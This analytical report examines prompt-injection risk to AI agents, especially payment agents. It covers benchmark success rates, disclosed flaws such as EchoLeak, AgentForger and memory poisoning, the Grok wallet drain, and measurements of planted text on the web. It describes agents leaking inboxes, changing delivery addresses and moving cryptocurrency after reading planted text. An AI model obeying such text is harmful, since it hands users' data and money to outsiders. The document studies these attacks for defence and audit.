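The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds a figure of 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so the difference would, if anything, favour the competitors. But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it had helped to organise the competition that the benchmark grew out of. The 1.0% it reported for Claude Fable 5.1 in September comes from the revised benchmark, so it does not belong in this table.

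Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that refine their text. In coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A safeguard that inspects tool results for injections reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. The attacker had practised on earlier models in the same scenarios but did not adapt to Opus 5 itself, so the test falls short of the standard that Nasr and colleagues recommend.

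Professional testers wrote the attacks for 129 browser scenarios, each with ten attempts. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which inspects tool results and checks actions. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate with auto mode could still be about 2% of scenarios. An attacker who prepared specifically for auto mode might also do better.

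### From one attempt to fifteen

The two figures for Opus 5 contain some information about where its weaknesses lie. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the whole gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The attempts therefore do not seem to be independent with the same chance of success.

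As with CAISI's five attacker goals, the most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if Opus 5 were vulnerable in only one of the 28 scenarios, with a 5.6% chance of failure per attempt there, the average for a single attempt would be 5.6% ÷ 28 = 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker would succeed in the weak scenario about 58% of the time, and the average over all scenarios would be 58% ÷ 28 ≈ 2.1%. That is close to the reported figure, although many other distributions would also fit.

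If a firm's invoice agent resembled the weak scenario, an attacker who sent fifteen hostile invoices would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, whereas in any of the other scenarios the attacker could keep trying without result. The firm cannot tell from the published average which scenario its agent resembles.

The gap between reported success rates and those expected from independent attempts is wider for less resistant models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported rate is 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, while independent attempts would give about 38% within 15. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If those attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

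None of this affects the average number of successes when an attacker sends the same text to many firms. At 0.2% per attempt, a thousand hostile invoices that agents read would redirect two payments on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence affects only how the successes cluster. They might occur at two unrelated firms, or at several firms whose agents share a weakness.

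### Why the rates are not comparable

The same model can have very different attack success rates in tests that use different attacks and rules for success. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the Arena, where many attempts came from people with little experience and the agent usually had to conceal the attack. The rate was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the Arena, and 4.7% for the "very strong" attacks of the earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

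Developers' reports on GPT-5.6 differ even more. Wallace and colleagues reran human-written attacks from the 2025 competition and, after correcting one grading error, found that none succeeded. Anthropic's figure of 20.0% within 15 attempts comes from newer attacks, which testers selected because they worked on several models. A buyer who saw only one of these results might conclude that GPT-5.6 was nearly immune or that it was easy to hijack.

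Which of two models looks safer can also depend on the test. Claude Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Even a single setting can have opposite effects in different environments. Extended reasoning reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

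An agent's resistance also depends on how it interacts with a computer. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

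Buyers cannot easily compare models' resistance to prompt injection by reading the developers' documents, because each developer chooses its own tests. VentureBeat's comparison of documents from spring 2026 lists a public benchmark, an adaptive attacker and an internal browser test for Anthropic, and an internal test of connected services for OpenAI. Even if every model faced the same attacks under the same conditions, the comparison would be fair only if the attackers had put equal effort into each model, because attacks adapted to one model may miss the weaknesses of another.

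### Stronger attackers against the newest models

Attackers can use better models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues noted that the success rate of attacks taken from the Arena had fallen below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then tested seven models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, against a team of AI agents that worked together to find injections.

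In the 100 scenarios from Kurakin and colleagues, the attacker has a harmless goal. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record some blood pressure readings. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. A model that would otherwise obey a stranger's instruction may refuse to delete files simply because it recognises the danger, so the researchers chose harmless goals.

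The table gives the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, also built on Gemini 4 Argon, found a successful attack:

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

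Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant than the models before it, which suggests that Google's training has improved. But the measured resistance depends heavily on the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three older Gemini models as the attacker, no attack on Argon succeeded within 150 attempts. A developer who tested Argon only with those attackers would have measured perfect resistance. The comparison in *PIPETTE* used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, so the models trained there could do worse against a stronger one.

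The test conditions again favoured the attacker. Google turned off the classifiers and other defences that normally surround its models, and the attacker could revise the text after seeing how the agent responded to each attempt. A fraudster would struggle to send one firm 320 versions of an invoice unnoticed, but someone with access to the same model could test versions privately and send only the one that worked, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine.

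These results are especially relevant to payments because the injected goals were harmless. A model can often recognise an order to delete every file as dangerous, but a transfer of an ordinary amount to an unfamiliar account looks like normal work for an agent that pays suppliers. If part of a model's measured resistance comes from recognising harm, a test that uses alarming goals will overstate how well the model resists an injection that redirects one routine payment.

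## What disclosed flaws, incidents and traffic measurements show

Researchers who test a model choose the attack and define success, so even a careful test cannot establish what happens to agents in ordinary use. Evidence about ordinary use comes from flaws that researchers demonstrated in real products, thefts, and counts of hostile text in circulation. A theft shows that an attack succeeded outside a test, whereas a demonstration shows only that an attack could work on the version tested. Counts of hostile text measure attempts, many of which may never reach an agent that could do harm.

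### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files, including emails from strangers. Text planted in an email could make Copilot put confidential information into an answer in a form that sent it to the attacker. The employee only had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, without opening it or clicking on anything.

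Copilot had permission for everything it did. It could read the confidential files because the employee could, and it was designed to answer questions. The attacker changed only what went into one answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said that no customer had been affected.

Outsiders cannot easily check a statement like that, because a successful attack would have looked like an employee asking a question and getting a reply. The Record reported the same difficulty with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT that OpenAI fixed in 2025. The researchers who found it said the traffic looked like "sanctioned assistant activity" from the outside.

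### The July 2026 disclosures

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that four pieces of research from July 2026 exposed the same underlying flaw. But they differ considerably in how an outsider gets the agent to act, and the one on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome involved no planted text.

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude work in a user's browser. Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could forge the click that starts one of nine preset tasks. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the finding.

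Anthropic had written the prompt that the model received, and only the signal that the user had requested it was false. The attack changed whether the task started, a decision made by the software around the model. Training the model to resist planted text would therefore not have helped, and Manifold got the same result whichever Claude model was running. Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to the confused deputy problem in the narrow sense, because the failure was in checking who made the request.

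After an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed let other extensions send Claude any prompt, Anthropic restricted them in May to the nine tasks, but the restriction did not establish who had requested a task. Manifold reported this remaining problem on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying issue. The Hacker News found the problem still present on 14 July. By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and users can more easily question an approval box for a task they didn't request than a wrong account number. If the user has turned approvals off, the task runs silently.

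Later in July, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) disclosed AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees can build to work with their company's apps. If an employee clicked a manipulated link, ChatGPT created an agent under that employee's account. The agent could use the apps the employee had connected without the usual approvals, and it checked the attacker's inbox for instructions every five minutes, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity told OpenAI about the flaw on 4 June and that OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June.

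AgentForger gave the attacker a whole agent that the company had never decided to deploy, and that would have kept running even if the company had switched off its known agents. That makes it a more serious failure than a redirected decision, but weaker evidence about how often a properly deployed agent makes one bad payment. The forged records that Choi and colleagues published the same month are closer to the invoice case, because the agent continued the user's task but got a fact wrong.

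Text planted in an agent's memory can affect its decisions in later sessions. Researchers at Cisco poisoned the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions, and it then gave the user insecure advice. A programmer who followed that advice would have had no reason to connect it with something the agent had read in an earlier session. Anthropic removed the capability the researchers had used from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

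An agent's permissions can also change without any attack. From mid-May to the end of June, PromptArmor tracked the connectors through which Claude and ChatGPT reach outside services, and 37% of them changed. The changes it describes include new tools and wider permissions, such as the right to edit or delete, and users rarely receive a notice or a new consent request. An agent that its owner judged safe in May because it could only read might therefore no longer have been read-only by July.

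### A changed delivery address

The demonstration most like a redirected payment came in August 2026, when Zenity showed attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes one in which ChatGPT Atlas filled the user's Amazon cart and replaced the delivery address with the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the checkout, but Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order on the user's card.

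The safeguards covered Atlas's own checkout, but the same purchase could be made through someone else's agent. Atlas had also resisted the web-page attack that Choi and colleagues tried, so its success against one method did not reliably predict how it would do against others.

In another demonstration, the user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox containing an email the attacker had prepared. Claude sent the inbox's contents to the attacker and shared the user's Google Drive, even in the mode that asks before acting. Some vendors released fixes, while others declined and described the behaviour as intended. Perplexity blocked its Comet browser from reading local files, but Zenity bypassed the block twice. OpenAI was already about to shut down its Atlas browser.

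Notebookcheck's account includes no success rates. An attack that works on stage may have failed many times in preparation, and researchers seldom publish attacks that never worked. A long list of demonstrations shows that many products have had weaknesses, but it can't show how likely a given agent is to fail.

### The wallet transfer of May 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. Bankr is a service whose AI agent carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok's account. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that whoever controlled the X account controlled the wallet, and that neither Bankr's nor xAI's staff controlled the wallet.

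In May 2026 someone sent Grok a message in Morse code, and Grok's response led Bankr's agent to transfer 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB out of Grok's wallet. A membership token in the wallet had widened the range of transfers it could make. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the membership token as a gift that the attacker used, while CryptoSlate treats it as only part of the explanation.

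Grok was entitled to write posts, and Bankr's agent was entitled to move the tokens at the request of Grok's account. The attacker used these permissions without stealing a password or a key. Bankr's agent could recognise the account, but could not tell from that whether anyone entitled to the money wanted it moved. The finance agent that paid because of a line in an email had the same problem.

The transfer was an added action, since no legitimate user had asked for one. No one at xAI had set Grok up to manage money either, whereas the firm with forty invoices chose its agent and gave it a budget. The case is good evidence that valid authority doesn't prevent a theft, but much weaker evidence about payment agents whose owners have set limits and keep a register of approved accounts.

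OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at between $150,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto reports that about 80% of the money was returned and that the rest was in dispute. At the lower valuation, the disputed share is roughly $30,000. The number of reports adds little certainty, because the summary in the OECD's entry is AI-generated, the AI Incident Database collects press articles, and much of the detail comes from Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer.

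The central facts are nevertheless unusually easy to check, because the tokens moved on a public blockchain and the messages were public posts. At an ordinary company, both the planted text and the payment would be in private records. That may be partly why this case is the clearest of the few public examples, as of early December 2026, of money lost through one redirected action. The Instagram takeovers at Meta affected far more people but came from a missing check on an email address.

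Theft through a company's own AI tool can happen without planted text. An intruder who has a staff member's access can give the tool instructions directly, and a defence that separates trusted from untrusted input would accept them as trusted. Such a theft should not count as a loss from prompt injection.

### Hostile text on web pages

Google published the most quoted measurement in April 2026. Its researchers searched several monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to find known phrases and Gemini to separate real injections from other text, such as articles about injection, and then people reviewed the results. Detections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

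Google's post gives no count behind the 32% rise in malicious cases, so it could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and if Google compared raw counts, a larger snapshot in February would account for some of the increase. The malicious category covered data theft and commands to destroy files. Google put attempts to make assistants promote a business in a separate category, so the 32% leaves out a common way of swaying an agent's choice. Most of the malicious examples were crude, and Google attributed them mainly to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

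Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do provide a total. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 known phrases and found 27,860 matches. After review, 12,075 of these were real injections, on 9,676 pages at 285 sites. The rate is

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages in a million

They found about 3,300 more through two search engines for internet-connected servers. Because they searched for injections directly, these results add examples but don't show how common injections are.

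Few of the injections look like attempts to steal. Of the 15,387 in the combined collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI, and about 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation, like the hidden requests for praise in manuscripts. Many others would only have spoiled the output, for example by making the model return random numbers. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections found on Common Crawl on their own sites, while 220 (1.8%) were in visitors' comments.

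Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of these injections on 13 models by asking them to summarise the pages. When given the page as plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs overall, and the smaller models did so in 8%. When given the page's HTML, the models followed it in 1.1% of runs, but a fifth of all the HTML runs ended in errors because the pages were too long for some models. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and still followed it. The models only wrote summaries, so the results do not show how often an agent would have gone on to take a harmful action.

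A search for known English phrases misses disguised or unfamiliar attacks, and the archive leaves out most social media, pages behind a login, and pages that sites show only to AI agents, so the figure of 8 in a million is a lower bound for the public web. It is almost useless for estimating how common attacks are in email or invoices. The message that emptied Grok's wallet was posted on X, which Common Crawl does not cover.

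Reports of individual web pages show that some people plant injections to get money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites, whose aims included fraud. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* presents cases from Palo Alto Networks' monitoring, but Khodayari and colleagues note that it does not estimate how common they are.

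Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint thought that the same templates appearing on several sites suggested organised tooling, but the templates could also have been copied. Khodayari and colleagues saw no evidence of coordination in the larger collection, although 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections, including the harmless ones.

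The attempts by known businesses are easier to interpret. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their sites to plant instructions in the memory of visitors' assistants. VPNCentral's *AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks Target Assistant Memory* reports more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A visitor clicks expecting a summary, but the click also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the instruction arrives through the visitor's own click, a defence that allows whatever the user sends would not block it. Nobody knows how many later recommendations these prompts changed.

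### Detections in traffic, and criminal tools

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts prompts that the company's own security products observed, which is closer to actual use than counting web pages that an agent may never read. The share of long prompts that these products flagged as malicious rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% in May, which implies roughly 0.2% in March. The rate for short prompts hardly changed.

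The report does not state how many prompts the products examined. It describes the 1% as a share of everything observed in May, but its chart plots separate rates for short and long prompts, so the figure may apply only to the long ones. The report links the rise to indirect injection because long prompts tend to contain documents, web pages and tool results. This inference is reasonable, but length alone doesn't show who wrote the text or what they wanted.

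False alarms could make up a large part of a rate this low. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 200 would produce a rate of 0.5% even if there were no attacks. Check Point says that prompts came to include more outside material as companies adopted agents. A change in the kind of material could increase false alarms as well as attacks, so people would need to check a sample of flagged prompts by hand to tell how much of the fivefold rise came from attacks.

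There is less evidence about criminals' tools. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence of interest and perhaps investment, but evidence of harm would require victims or recovered payments. Check Point Research describes kits on sale in criminal forums, but buyers use them to remove the safety limits from coding agents they run themselves. Such a kit may help someone break into a company without redirecting any of the company's own agents.

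### Why there are so few confirmed losses

Attacks on agents that can move money may be rare. Defences may stop most of them. Or redirected decisions may pass for ordinary errors, so that nobody counts them. The number of publicly confirmed losses, *C*, depends on all of these:

*C* = *E* × *s* × *d*

Here *E* is the number of times an agent that could cause a loss reads text meant to redirect it, *s* is the share of those attempts that succeed, and *d* is the share of successes that somebody traces to the text and makes public. If agents read 500 hostile documents in a year, 0.2% of the attempts succeed and every success is made public, the public record contains one loss. If agents read 10,000 hostile documents, 1% of the attempts succeed and 1% of the successes are made public, the record still contains one loss, but 100 occurred.

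The web measurements suggest that serious attacks are rare, since most of the text found was crude or not meant to steal. Google says this is because attackers used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and because the systems they compromised often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable. Fraudsters who could already deceive an accounts clerk with a false invoice may also have had little reason to learn a new method.

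Some of the gap must exist because the strongest models resist injection, since attacks on them succeeded in well under 1% of attempts in some tests. But many agents run on weaker models, and attackers succeed much more often when they can make more attempts or use a better model of their own. A bank that questions a transfer can also prevent a loss without anyone learning that planted text caused the transfer.

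Unnoticed redirection is the hardest explanation to dismiss, because it would produce the same absence of reports as the other two. A payment to the wrong account looks like a data-entry mistake or ordinary invoice fraud, and a firm that recovers the money may not investigate further. A clerk who pays a doubtful bill on an agent's advice might never learn that anything was wrong. Even the account takeovers at Meta went on for about six weeks before the company discovered them.

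### Records that would separate the explanations

A log that contains only the payee, the amount and the time cannot explain why the agent chose an account. The firm would need to keep the exact text of every document and tool result that the agent read, each action it proposed, including those that a check blocked, and the source of each argument. It would also need confirmation from outside the agent's own records, such as the supplier's statement of which account is correct. The three explanations would leave different patterns:

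| Main reason for few known losses | Documents the agent read | Actions the agent proposed | Payments confirmed with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare | Hardly any planted text | Few that serve an outsider | Almost all correct |
| Defences work | Planted text fairly often | Few that serve an outsider, or many that a check blocked | Almost all correct |
| Redirections go unnoticed | Planted text before some payments | Some that serve an outsider and ran | Wrong accounts that nobody had reported |

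Finding planted text alongside a wrong payment would not prove that the text caused the payment. An investigator could rerun the task on the same model version with and without the text, as Wang and colleagues do in their benchmark. Each version of the task would need several runs because the agent's output varies. If the agent pays the wrong account either way, the case may be ordinary invoice fraud.

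Searching the stored documents for known phrases would miss new attacks, so the firm should also check a random sample of payments that nobody has questioned. If auditors check *n* randomly chosen payments and find none redirected, they can be about 95% confident that the share of payments redirected is below 3 ÷ *n*. With 3,000 payments, pooled from many firms, the limit would be 0.1%. If those firms' agents make a million payments a year, up to a thousand could still be redirected.

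Such an audit would count the payments that agents made after reading outsiders' text, which an owner needs to know to judge the risk. The published measurements lack this total, since Google counted injections in an archive of web pages and Check Point counted prompts. Invoices and emails contain private information, so firms that keep this text for an audit would have to limit who can see it and how long they keep it.

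Confirming account numbers would not reveal planted text that changed the agent's decision on an invoice from "hold" to "pay", because the money still goes to the right supplier. The firm would have to rerun a sample of the agent's decisions without the suspect passages, or have a clerk judge the same invoices without seeing the agent's answers.
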